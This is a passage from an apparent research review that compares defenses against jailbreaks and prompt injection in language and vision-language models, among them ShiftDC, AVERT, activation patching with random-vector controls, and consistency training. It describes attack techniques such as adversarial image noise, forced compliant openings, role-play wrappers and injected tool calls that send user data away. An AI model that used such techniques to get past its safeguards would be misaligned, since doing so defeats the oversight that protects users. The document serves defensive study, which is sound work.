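| Picture, noise and drawn words (HADES) | 80.8% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Blank image (JailbreakV-28K) | 47.3% | 29.1% | 7.3% | 9.1% |

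ShiftDC looks better on MM-SafetyBench here than in its own paper, partly because Jiang and colleagues used only the first seven scenarios, which leaves out the professional-advice scenarios. It does badly against optimised noise, small pixel changes that the attacker computes to weaken refusals. It does better when the attacker also adds drawn words, even though the attack as a whole gets stronger. The same happened on a second model. One likely reason is that a caption can repeat words drawn in the picture, which makes the captioned request look harmful, while noise adds nothing that a caption could mention.

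Jiang and colleagues are promoting a competing method, though they say they used the settings recommended in ShiftDC's paper. Neither method is much safer than the written instruction, which is about as safe as token reweighting and far safer than ShiftDC in several rows. But on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the instruction lowered the score for recognising what is in an image from 50.3 to 36.2. ShiftDC lowered it to 44.7, a larger loss than Zou and colleagues saw on their models, and token reweighting left it unchanged.

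### Turning the image down

Token reweighting needs no reference run. To choose the factors α by which it scales the image tokens, it minimises

L(α) = f(α)·d / |d| + c |f(1) − f(α)|

Here f(α) is the last token's activation after scaling the image tokens, f(1) is that activation without scaling, and d is a direction from harmful towards harmless requests. The first term falls as the request looks more harmful. The second grows as the activation moves away from f(1), and c, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two. The search starts with every scaling factor at 1 and takes four small steps to lower the objective. The defense then drops the tokens with the lowest factors, which saves some computation later.

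The method uses trusted inputs only to obtain d, which comes from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. It weakens the part of the input that the attacker controls and relies on the model to refuse on its own. This isn't a transplant, because the method doesn't replace any activations with ones from another run.

It does have to choose the right tokens. Jiang and colleagues showed a model a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building and scaled all the image tokens equally. At a factor of 0.3 the model described a man with a remote control in a cozy room with a fireplace, and at 0.1 it saw a man with a torch outside a warehouse. With separately chosen factors, it described the man, the dog and the fire. (It also gave the man a fire extinguisher. Jiang and colleagues count the extinguisher as a hallucination when equal scaling at 0.5 produces it, but mark their own method's description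 as accurate.)

### Erasing without replacing

An attacker can also use an image for prompt injection by adding noise that makes the model output text the attacker chose, such as a tool call that sends the user's question to a stranger. Refusing doesn't help the user in this case, because they asked a legitimate question and want an answer.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, defend against this by comparing each image with clean ones, which sounds like a transplant. But no clean values go into the suspect run. They use 273 clean images to learn the usual statistics of each attention head's output. For a new image, they find the few directions in which it departs most from those statistics, and they remove these directions from the value vectors of the image tokens:

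v' = v − Pv

A transplant along the same directions would be v' = v + P(v_ref − v). This matches erasure only if Pv_ref is zero, meaning that the clean image has nothing along those directions. It usually has something there, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the same directions carry ordinary visual information. They therefore erase only when the model's first answer looks injected. One sign is that the answer becomes much less likely after erasure. Another is that it stays likely when they replace the user's question with an unrelated one, such as "What is 17 plus 25?"

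On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing a small part of the internal state lowered the success rate of one family of injection attacks from 95.2% to 1.7%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether replacing that part with clean values would work better.

In another experiment, they made the attacks themselves, so they had the clean original of every image and could measure exactly how the attack changed the value vectors. They averaged this change over the image tokens and removed that single direction. This stopped 90% of the successful attacks of one type and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%. When they estimated the direction from clean-image statistics alone, without the originals, the figures were 93% and 43%. For this kind of attack, the defender lost fairly little by having averages instead of the clean original of each image.

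After erasure, though, the model doesn't always answer the user's actual question. Nguyen and colleagues found that models defended with AVERT answered it for 59.5–70.4% of attacked inputs, depending on the model. In one case, the user asks about the breed of the dog in a picture of a baseball player. The model says there is no dog when given the clean image, but after the attack and erasure it says the dog is a Dachshund.

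DiffPure rebuilds each image with a separate image generator and runs the model on the result. It recovered more answers than AVERT, 75.8% on average against 64.1%. But like other methods that use the cleaned input's answer, it loses detail. Rebuilding blurs fine text, and DiffPure does this to every image, so the models kept only 67.5–89.3% of their ordinary performance, compared with at least 96% under AVERT.

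### What the second run costs

The time a transplant adds depends mostly on whether the model has to generate text to get its reference states, because it processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates new tokens one at a time. The Gemma experiment needed only a second pass over the prompt, while ShiftDC also needs the model to generate a caption.

Measurements of how much ShiftDC slows responses differ a lot. Zou and colleagues report that the average time per response on MM-SafetyBench rose from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly tripled on the open-ended questions of MM-Vet, from 3.65 seconds without a defense to 10.66 with ShiftDC. Token reweighting took 4.01 seconds in the same test.

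AVERT took 2.13 times as long as the undefended model on Qwen2-VL (4.25 seconds against 2.00). The extra time comes from scoring the first answer again under different conditions and rewriting it if it looks injected, not from a trusted run, which AVERT doesn't use. In the same comparison, a defense that only adds a precomputed steering vector took no longer than the undefended model.

A second reading could nearly double an agent's computation, because agents have long inputs and short outputs. An agent may read 30,000 tokens of email and web pages to write a 50-token tool call. The defender can avoid some of the extra computation by processing everything before the first untrusted token once and reusing the cache, since that text is the same in both runs.

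Memory also matters if the defender copies whole states. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces about 131,000 numbers for each token. At two bytes each, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 260 megabytes. ShiftDC needs only the last token's activations, so it stores a thousandth as much.

### Nothing yet for injected text

A literature search found no test of copying internal states from a trusted run into a suspect one at run time as a defense against prompt injection in text. In the nearest work, Russinovich instead subtracts a fixed direction, and Yu and colleagues pull activations back towards an average over benign prompts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* uses training to build the trusted states into the model's weights.

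Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, read the model's activations but don't change them. They train a probe on the activations to recognise whether the latest tool result contains an injection. When it detects one, they insert a short passage of reasoning against following injected instructions, and the model continues from there. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

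In all eight models they studied, the activation just before the agent's turn showed whether an injection was present, even when the attack succeeded. The models therefore had the information but failed to act on it. This is a problem for transplants, because overwriting that activation with one from a run without the injection also deletes the sign that something is wrong. The agent might then ignore the attack, but it would have less information for warning the user.

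A version of ShiftDC for text would avoid some of these problems. The defender would run the agent once on a cleaned copy of the tool output and copy only the component of its internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data. The firewall in the previous section already produces cleaned copies, and Yu and colleagues have found such a direction. The search found no work that combined the two and attacked the result.

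## Does the trusted content do the work, or does any disturbance?

A transplant might stop an attack even if the trusted states supply nothing that the attacked run lacked. A safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary questions sensibly, and an attack has to keep it from doing so. If the attack is fragile, any large enough disturbance, whatever its content, may break it, and the model then falls back on its default behaviour.

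Researchers can distinguish the two explanations with a matched control, which repeats the intervention at the same layer and tokens using a vector that lacks the trusted content. A random vector of the same size tests whether disturbance alone is enough, while a state from an unrelated prompt tests whether any natural state will do. The interpretability study *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a stricter donor, a prompt that follows the same rule as the matched one but contains different words. It also patches randomly chosen attention heads, and attributes the effect to the circuit only if the matched donor outperforms both controls.

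Without a control, more data doesn't help determine whether the trusted content caused the repairs. Suppose the true clean state repairs 50 of 100 attacked runs. A random vector might also repair 50, or none, and the results for the clean state would look the same either way. Tai proves a general version of this point. The same point applies to the Gemma experiment of Irpan and colleagues, who report no such control.

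### A harmless prompt restores refusal too

Kwon ran the most thorough controls on a safety transplant. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, forcing the answer to begin with "Sure, here is" lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Kwon first averaged the activations at the end of many harmful prompts and wrote this average over the model's state at the start of the attacked answer. This restored refusals to 97–100% at each of the four layers tested. The average from harmless prompts restored refusals to the same level, so the first result doesn't show that the model had recovered its knowledge that the request was harmful. Both averages also brought refusals to 100% on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family.

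Kwon calls this generic disruption, which may go slightly too far, because the harmless average isn't an arbitrary vector. It comes from the last token of a prompt, where a model is about to begin its answer, so it may carry a signal that the answer starts there. That alone could cancel the forced opening. Writing a random vector into the same place would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the donor didn't need to contain anything about harm, because the harmful request was still in the cache and the model could evaluate it afresh.

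Kwon got a more specific result with a smaller edit, training a probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and adding the probe's direction to the activations of the answer. At layer 12 this restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests, while 24 random vectors of the same size averaged 14%. At layer 8 the figures were 33% and 16%. The harm direction therefore matters, but random vectors reproduced about a third of the effect at layer 12 and about half at layer 8.

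Results for the random vectors also ranged from 0% to 60% at both layers, and the best one beat the harm direction. A researcher who tested only one random vector could therefore reach almost any conclusion.

### Transferring the difference between refusing and complying

In the edit that held up best, described earlier, Kwon adds the average difference between plain runs, where the model refuses, and attacked runs, where it complies. Adding this difference over the early part of the answer raised refusals to 74% on the 100 test prompts, while a random vector of the same size restored no refusals. The same procedure on Phi-3-mini gave 69%, against 2% for the random control.

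The edit caused little over-refusal. On harmless requests with the same forced opening, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%.

This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, though the 0% would be more convincing if it were averaged over as many random vectors as in the earlier control, where results varied widely. The result is weaker evidence that the vector encodes a decision to refuse. Perhaps the vector mostly undoes the forced opening and lets the model respond as it otherwise would, which would explain why the model still answered most of the harmless requests. One test would be to compute the difference vector from harmless prompts with and without the forced opening. If that vector restored refusals just as well, the effect would not depend on using runs in which the model refused.

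The experiment also followed each answer for only 18 generated tokens, and Kwon detected refusals by looking for set phrases. A separate check of the text gave some support to this method, finding less harmful content where refusals had returned. But a model can apologize and then comply a paragraph later, and 18 tokens are too few to show whether it did.

### Where in the answer the edit has to go

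Kwon also varied which part of the answer received the harm direction. The window covered the forced opening and the next 18 tokens, so its first half contained the opening and roughly the first seven tokens the model wrote itself.

| Part of the answer edited | Strength | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| First position only | normal | 9% |
| First half | normal | 42% |
| Second half | double | 6% |
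| Whole window | normal | 41% |
| Whole window | half | 0% |

The early part accounts for the entire effect, and spreading a weaker edit over more tokens doesn't compensate. The difference between refusing and complying states showed a similar pattern, with 13% for the first token alone and 78% for the whole answer.

Within the early part, the harm direction has to cover the attacker's own words. In a further test, editing the first half restored 57% of refusals when the edit included the forced opening, and at most 3% when it covered only generated tokens. This fits the coverage dilemma described earlier.

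Editing the prompt as well as the answer makes the edit less selective. When Kwon used the harm direction at layer 12 to edit only the answer, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Editing all positions raised these rates to 58% and 40%. Kwon's explanation is that adding the vector to the prompt changes how the model reads it, so a harmless request starts to look harmful.

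Even then, only a narrow range of strengths is usable. Raising the strength by half brought refusals of harmful requests to 74% but refusals of harmless ones to 28%, and doubling it made the text collapse. The edit restored 86% of refusals when the forced opening was "Sure," but only 6–12% when it was the longer "Sure, here is a detailed step-by-step guide:", and an attacker can easily add those words. The effect also fell from 50% to 21% when the model chose its words with some randomness, as deployed chatbots usually do.

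### What comes back when the attack loses its grip

If disruption works because the model returns to its default, the result should depend on that default. Kwon tested this without a donor state, by blocking attention from the early answer to the forced opening. On the safety-trained Qwen model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing an equal amount of attention to other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%.

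Kwon then repeated this on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% under the control. So the opening can elicit harmful content even when there is no safety mechanism to defeat. A language model continues the text it is given, and text that begins "Sure, here is" usually goes on to provide what was requested. Blocking attention weakens this effect in both models, but only the safety-trained one has learned to refuse instead.

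Harmful content can fall without a rise in refusals, even in a safety-trained model. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, blocking attention lowered harmful content from 16% to 0%, while the rate under the control was 23%. Refusals changed little, from 24% to 20%. A defender who counted only refusals would have concluded that blocking attention had failed.

### Random vectors repair hijacked arithmetic

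Tai's hijacked maths problems allow a similar test on a different kind of attack. One wrapper mixes a misleading riddle into the question, another puts wrongly solved examples before it, and a third adds a user's confident but incorrect claim. Tai used two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and kept only problems that the model solved in plain form but got wrong with the wrapper. A problem therefore counts as repaired when the model gives the right number again.

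The transplant changes one layer's activation for the first token of the answer. With the riddle wrapper, this repaired 47% of answers on Qwen2.5-7B and 39% on Llama3-8B, each tested on 100 problems. These effects are large for a change to one vector, and they look like evidence that the clean state contained the solution, or at least a good start on it.

Tai then compared donors. The random vectors had the same spread of values as a real state. The last column is for a state from the wrong layer of the clean run.

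| Model and wrapper | Problems | True clean state | Random vector | All zeros | Clean state, other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 22 | 45% | 36–50% | 41% | 14% |

With the riddle wrapper, patching in a random vector worked about as well as patching in the true clean state. A random vector contains no information about the problem, so the model must have worked out the right answer from the question in the prompt. Most plausibly, the patch turns the first step of the answer away from what the attacker intended, and the model then solves the problem as it normally would.

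Some disturbances worked better than others, though. Zeros repaired fewer riddle cases than random vectors of normal size, and a real state from the wrong layer was sometimes much worse than noise. The trusted content also seems to matter in one case, wrong examples on Llama3-8B, where the clean state beat the random vector by 18 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 28). Tai treats this result as provisional because it rests on a single random seed. Even there, the random vector achieved about three quarters of what the clean state did.

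A stored state from a different problem falls between noise and a perfectly matched reference. In a smaller test on 31 riddle cases, a single stored state used throughout repaired 17, the matched clean state 19, random vectors 12 and zeros 5. The sample is too small to rank the stored state against the matched one. If the result held up, a defender could save one good state in advance and reuse it on every input.

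The user's incorrect claim was harder to undo. Replacing the state for one token did not reliably help at any layer in either model. The contrast with the Gemma result is less surprising given that the edit there covered every layer and at least several prompt tokens. Attacks of the same general kind may require edits to quite different numbers of layers and tokens.

### A repair that also appears where nothing is broken

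In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions along with a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option, then patched in states from runs without the claim. They checked the transplant by comparing questions where the claim had changed the model's answer with questions where it hadn't, rather than by changing the donor.

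They measured how far each patch restored the margin m, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the suggested one:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

If the margin is 4 without the claim, −2 with it and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored 3 of the 6 points lost, so R is 0.5. An initial scan found places in the model where R was higher for questions whose answers the claim had changed. The difference disappeared when those places were tested again, and it reversed on held-out questions. None of the seven tests showed that the patch restored more where the claim had done damage.

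That doesn't prove the patch is useless. Where the claim barely moved the margin, the denominator is small, so a slight change can produce a large R. Li and colleagues cap the score at 1, and they say this limits what one can infer. Still, the scan alone could easily have been published as a success.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had the same model judge whether pieces of code were vulnerable. They set its activations along a direction associated with identifying vulnerabilities to their average value, which changed 15 of 59 verdicts. Doing the same for each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The meaningful direction had a larger effect, but without the comparison to random directions, its importance would have been overestimated.

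### Selecting, freezing and auditing a patch

Tai proposes a procedure for avoiding these mistakes. It has three stages:

1. **Select.** Try the clean donor at many layers and for different numbers of tokens on a first set of problems. Check that the differences between layers are larger than chance would produce.
2. **Freeze.** Fix the layer and the number of tokens.
3. **Audit.** On new problems, compare the clean donor with random, zero and other-layer donors at exactly that setting.

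The middle stage matters because the layer that scores best among many does so partly by luck. With the riddle wrapper on Qwen, the chosen setting repaired 60% of the 30 problems used to select it, 47% in a rerun on 100 problems, and 40% in the audit. The best layer also varied with the problems used. For Llama3-8B with wrong examples, Tai repeatedly split the problems in half and looked for the best layer in each half. The two halves never had the same best layer, although they did share a broader band of useful layers.

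How many problems does the audit need? Run each one with both the clean and the random donor. Score the pair +1 if only the clean donor repairs the answer, −1 if only the random one does, and 0 if they have the same result. The average score D̂ estimates the clean donor's true advantage D. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

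P(|D̂ − D| > Δ) ≤ 2e^(−nΔ²/2)

Here n is the number of pairs and Δ is the error one is willing to accept. To keep the probability of a larger error below α, set the right-hand side to at most α and solve for n:

n ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / Δ²

For a 5% risk of missing the true advantage by more than 10 percentage points, α is 0.05 and Δ is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, so n must be at least 2 × 3.689 / 0.01 = 737.8, or 738 pairs. Halving the error to 5 points would take four times as many pairs.

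Tai's audits use at most 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the same bound guarantees an error of no more than about 27 points. Because the bound covers the worst case, Tai instead estimates tighter intervals by resampling the observed pairs. For the riddle wrapper, the estimated interval for the clean donor's advantage is −7 to +12 points on Llama3-8B and −15 to +11 points on Qwen.

Tai had decided in advance to count only an advantage of at least 25 points as large, and both intervals fall well below that. But an advantage of 10 points could justify a second run for a defender, and these audits can't rule one out. Tai reports that with a 10-point threshold the Llama3-8B result would be unresolved. The audit defaults also allow up to a 20% chance of mislabeling a setting. The audits therefore support only the claim that the clean donor has no large advantage with this wrapper.

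### States that no ordinary input produces

A control can show that the donor's content matters without showing how it takes effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. This can happen even when both runs are natural. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

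The projected transplants described earlier combine two runs in this way. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which do not affect what later layers compute, from "pernicious" ones, which activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. The model may then produce the expected answer through computation it does not normally use.

One safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited states are, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does to rule out what it calls "generic model disruption". It finds that its edited activations point in almost the same direction as the originals and have similar lengths, with differences well within the natural variation between inputs.

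That check is reasonable but can miss the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't alter normal behaviour, but some interventions activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far an edited state was from natural ones identified these interventions less accurately than guessing, because they were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

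It is less clear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in two older model families. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task were candidates, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that search from using the genuine directions. The risk seems greatest when someone optimises the intervention, as a defender does by adjusting a vector until the attacks stop. If the model takes a route that training never exercised, the defender has little reason to expect good outputs on the next input, even when the current output is good.

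### If any donor will do

If the controls show that a random vector works as well as the trusted state, that is partly good news for a defender, who would no longer need to find and align a reference.

This leaves a defense that works by disruption, which needs different evidence, starting with its effect on inputs that nobody has attacked. Tai's recovery rates don't measure that effect, because they cover only problems on which the attack had succeeded. A random vector that repairs 42% of hijacked answers might also spoil many correct ones, and a defender who can't tell which prompts carry an attack would have to apply it to all of them.

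Simpler ways to disturb an attack are also natural alternatives to patching. On 30 riddle problems, patching repaired 60% of Qwen's answers, and having the same model paraphrase the prompt repaired 50%. On Llama3-8B, patching repaired 40% and paraphrasing 33%. Paraphrasing also needs no access to the model's internals. The samples are small, and Tai offers the comparison as a sanity check rather than a ranking, but the results don't suggest that disturbing activations has a large advantage.

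Random changes also have unpredictable effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane to control refusal, and finds that a plane made of two random directions has little or no effect in five of six models. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that adding random directions can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 1–13%. The same kind of noise can therefore disrupt either an attack or a refusal, and a defender has to measure both effects.

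Tai doesn't offer the patch as a defense, and assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the chosen layer and number of tokens. Even under that assumption, a recovery rate of 47% means that more than half of the attacks would succeed.

Disruption works better as a defense against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. When a jailbreak fails, a refusal is acceptable, and safety-trained models tend to fall back on one. An agent with a hostile email in its context has no equally safe default, because the user wants a summary and the hostile instruction is still in the cache when the agent starts again.

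## Can the transplant be trained into the model's weights?

Developers who write practice attacks already have the clean prompts, so they can train the model to reach the trusted state without a second run. Irpan and colleagues call this activation consistency training.

### Copying a state by gradient descent

Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one. A frozen copy of the original model processes the clean prompt, and the model in training processes the wrapped one. Training lowers a number called the loss, which here is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers l and matching token positions t:

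L(θ) = mean over l, t of |h_θ(l, t, wrapped) − sg(h_0(l, t, clean))|²

Here θ stands for the weights in training, and h_0 comes from the frozen copy. The symbol sg is a stop-gradient, which tells the training procedure to treat the clean state as a constant. Without one, a model that processed both prompts with the same weights could also lower the loss by moving the clean state towards the wrapped one, and might learn to comply with the plain request too. (If the copy really is frozen, its states can't move anyway, and the stop-gradient just makes that explicit.)

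The link to the run-time transplant is close. Take the earlier example, with h = (4, 1) and h_ref = (2, 5). The squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20, and its gradient with respect to h is 2(h − h_ref) = (4, −8). A step of size η against the gradient gives

h − 2η(h − h_ref) = h + 2η(h_ref − h)

This is the transplant formula with λ = 2η. A step of 0.25 moves h to (3, 3), halfway between the two runs.

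Training can change activations only indirectly, through weights that every token of every prompt shares, so the match is approximate. But the correction also applies to prompts that nobody paired, and unlike a run-time patch on the prompt, it remains active while the model writes its answer.

### Six tokens at the end of the prompt

Irpan and colleagues trained only on the matching tokens at the end of both prompts, because training on all positions was unstable. A jailbreak that rephrases the request leaves few such tokens. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, gives the example of a direct request for instructions on explosives rewritten as a chemistry professor's question about risk assessment. The two prompts end in different words, so they share only about six formatting tokens, which mark the end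 of the user's message, the start of the model's turn and the start of its reasoning.

Six tokens with no content could be enough because they come last, so they can collect information from the whole prompt just before the model answers. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's attention-blocking experiment suggests that some jailbreaks have to act through them. Using only these tokens also makes the alignment trivial, and the same procedure works for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

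Even a loss of zero would not guarantee a clean answer, though, because the wrapper's own tokens remain in the cache.

There is also a risk that the training changes how the model handles ordinary prompts. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell add a second loss term to limit this:

L_total = L_attack + w · L_benign

The benign term compares the trained model with the frozen one on the same harmless prompt, so it grows whenever the trained model's states drift. In nearly all runs, w is 1. The clean states are computed once and stored, so each training step only has to process the wrapped prompt.

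### Teaching the answer instead of the state

The obvious alternative is to ignore the internal states and train on the answer. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training then teaches the model to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_i | wrapped prompt, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

If the model gives the next word of the clean answer a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Papers call training with this loss bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and abbreviate the activation version as ACT. Below, BCT is called output training and ACT is called activation training.

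Both methods take their targets from the model itself, so nobody has to write example answers. Irpan and colleagues argue that this avoids stale data, meaning answers that come from a weaker model or follow an outdated policy. Their evidence is mixed. When they used old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to train Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy, its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiments, however, answers from the previous generation of models were sometimes better targets than fresh ones.

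Output training fits an ordinary training pipeline because it needs no access to activations, but it ties the model to one particular answer. *SecOPD* (2026) loosens this constraint by letting the model being trained write its own answer to the attacked prompt. A frozen copy given the clean prompt scores that answer token by token. If the answer does the user's task and then follows the injection, the two parts can get different feedback.

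### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared activation training with output training on Gemma 2 (2B and 27B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two methods performed similarly on sycophancy, with scores within 2.5 points of each other on every model. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after activation training and 79.5% after output training. Gemini 2.5 Flash already did so 86.0% of the time before training, and neither method raised that figure much.

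In Gemma 2 2B, the run-time patch that motivated this training raised resistance from 49% to 86%. Activation training raised it from 49% to 64%, about two fifths of the patch's gain, so the weights seem to absorb only part of the patch's effect, at least with this amount of training. Updating only the second half of the layers raised resistance less, to 60%.

For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added text before and after them, or hid them in lists of harmless requests. They kept cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one test set, ClearHarm, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered.

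| Model | Attack success, untrained | After activation training | After output training | Harmless answered, untrained | After activation training | After output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
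| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

Output training was a much stronger defense than activation training on every model. Activation training left more than half of the attacks working on three of the five models. It hardly affected harmless requests, whereas after output training, Gemini refused about a quarter of them. There were only 105 harmless requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's refusal rate to how they chose among training runs, and expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would help. They had expected activation training either to fail or to be clearly better, and say they were wrong.

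The two methods also change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and activation training barely lowered the output loss. The answers differ in style too. When asked in the Quora role-play how to extract a drug ingredient, Gemini flatly refused after output training. After activation training, it stayed in character as the boastful expert but talked about the dangers instead of giving instructions.

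Combining the two methods didn't help, though it might be expected to if they do different things. Averaged over two test sets, attacks on Gemini succeeded 5.7% of the time with output training alone and 6.6% with both. However, Irpan and colleagues gave the activation loss a very small weight, so it may have had little influence on the combined training.

### Reasoning models and injected instructions

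Shah, Brinkmann and Angell repeated the comparison on five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Activation training should have an advantage on these models because it still supervises only about six tokens, while output training has to teach the whole reasoning trace, which can run to thousands.

They also extended both methods to prompt injection. The clean prompt contains an instruction and harmless data, and the wrapped prompt has an injected instruction in the data. The coverage dilemma doesn't arise because the developer keeps the harmless data in the clean prompt. They used 500 harmless prompts and 500 of these pairs, most of which had the injection simply inserted into the text.

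The next table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks. Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) puts injections into classification tasks in five formats. SEP places them at the start, middle or end of the user's input.

| Model | OPI, untrained | Activation training | Output training | SEP, untrained | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
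| Qwen3-8B | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 73.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 24.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 56.7% | 16.5% | 13.6% | 96.5% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3% | 29.6% | 4.4% | 73.2% | 21.7% | 14.7% |

Both methods nearly eliminated these attacks on the first three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, activation training left 29.6% of the OPI attacks working, against 4.4% for output training. It also lowered accuracy on the same tasks without an injection from 88.8% to 72.1%, while output training lowered it only to 86.0%. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training cut accuracy on tasks without an injection from 69.6% to 6.7%. Its low attack rate there counts for little because the model can no longer do the tasks.

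Two other defenses were also tested on Qwen3-8B. SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer answers to the real instruction over answers to the injected one, left 49.9% of the SEP attacks working. PromptArmor, which asks a model to find the injection so that software can remove it, left 51.8%. Neither comparison is quite fair, because SecAlign was not designed for reasoning models and PromptArmor works better with a stronger model as the guard.

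All of these are single-turn tests, in which the model reads some text and answers. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell did not test agents that call tools.

### Jailbreaks on the same five models

For jailbreaks, the training data was 100 harmless prompts and only about 100 pairs per model, because successful attacks are hard to collect in bulk. An attacking model had rewritten each harmful request, and the test used new requests rewritten in the same way.

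| Model | Attack success, untrained | Activation training | Output training | MMLU, untrained | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
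| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |

This roughly reverses the 2025 result. Activation training was far better on the two Qwen models and somewhat better on Gemma. Output training was ahead on Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B in the paper's table, although the text describes activation training's remaining attack success as "uniformly lower". Those two gaps amount to about one and four of the 98 test requests.

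The long reasoning traces may explain the reversal, but other things also changed. There was about a tenth as much data. Activation training made up to 70 passes over it, while most output training runs made four to six. The researchers also tuned activation training for each model but largely used one recipe for output training. I would not conclude from this that either method is generally better.

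The utility results are less reassuring than the attack results. Activation training lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training, so the earlier description of the method as weak but harmless no longer applies. MMLU is also the wrong test for over-refusal, as Canesse and colleagues found with steering. A model that had learned to refuse any request mentioning chemicals could still score well on both the attack and utility measures in this table.

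How both methods fare against an attacker trained to beat them is a separate matter, taken up later.

### Putting compliant reasoning into the model's mouth

A reasoning model usually complies with a request once it has concluded in its reasoning that it should. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested whether their trained models would still refuse after such reasoning. They took the reasoning that the untrained model had written in response to successful jailbreaks, inserted it into the trained model's turn, and let the trained model write only the final answer.

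All five models refused at least 98% of the time after activation training, but most followed the inserted reasoning and complied after output training. The researchers suggest that output training teaches the model to pair safe reasoning with safe answers, so replacing the reasoning changes the answer. Activation training corrects the six tokens before the reasoning starts, and the model can still attend to them when it answers, whatever reasoning comes in between.

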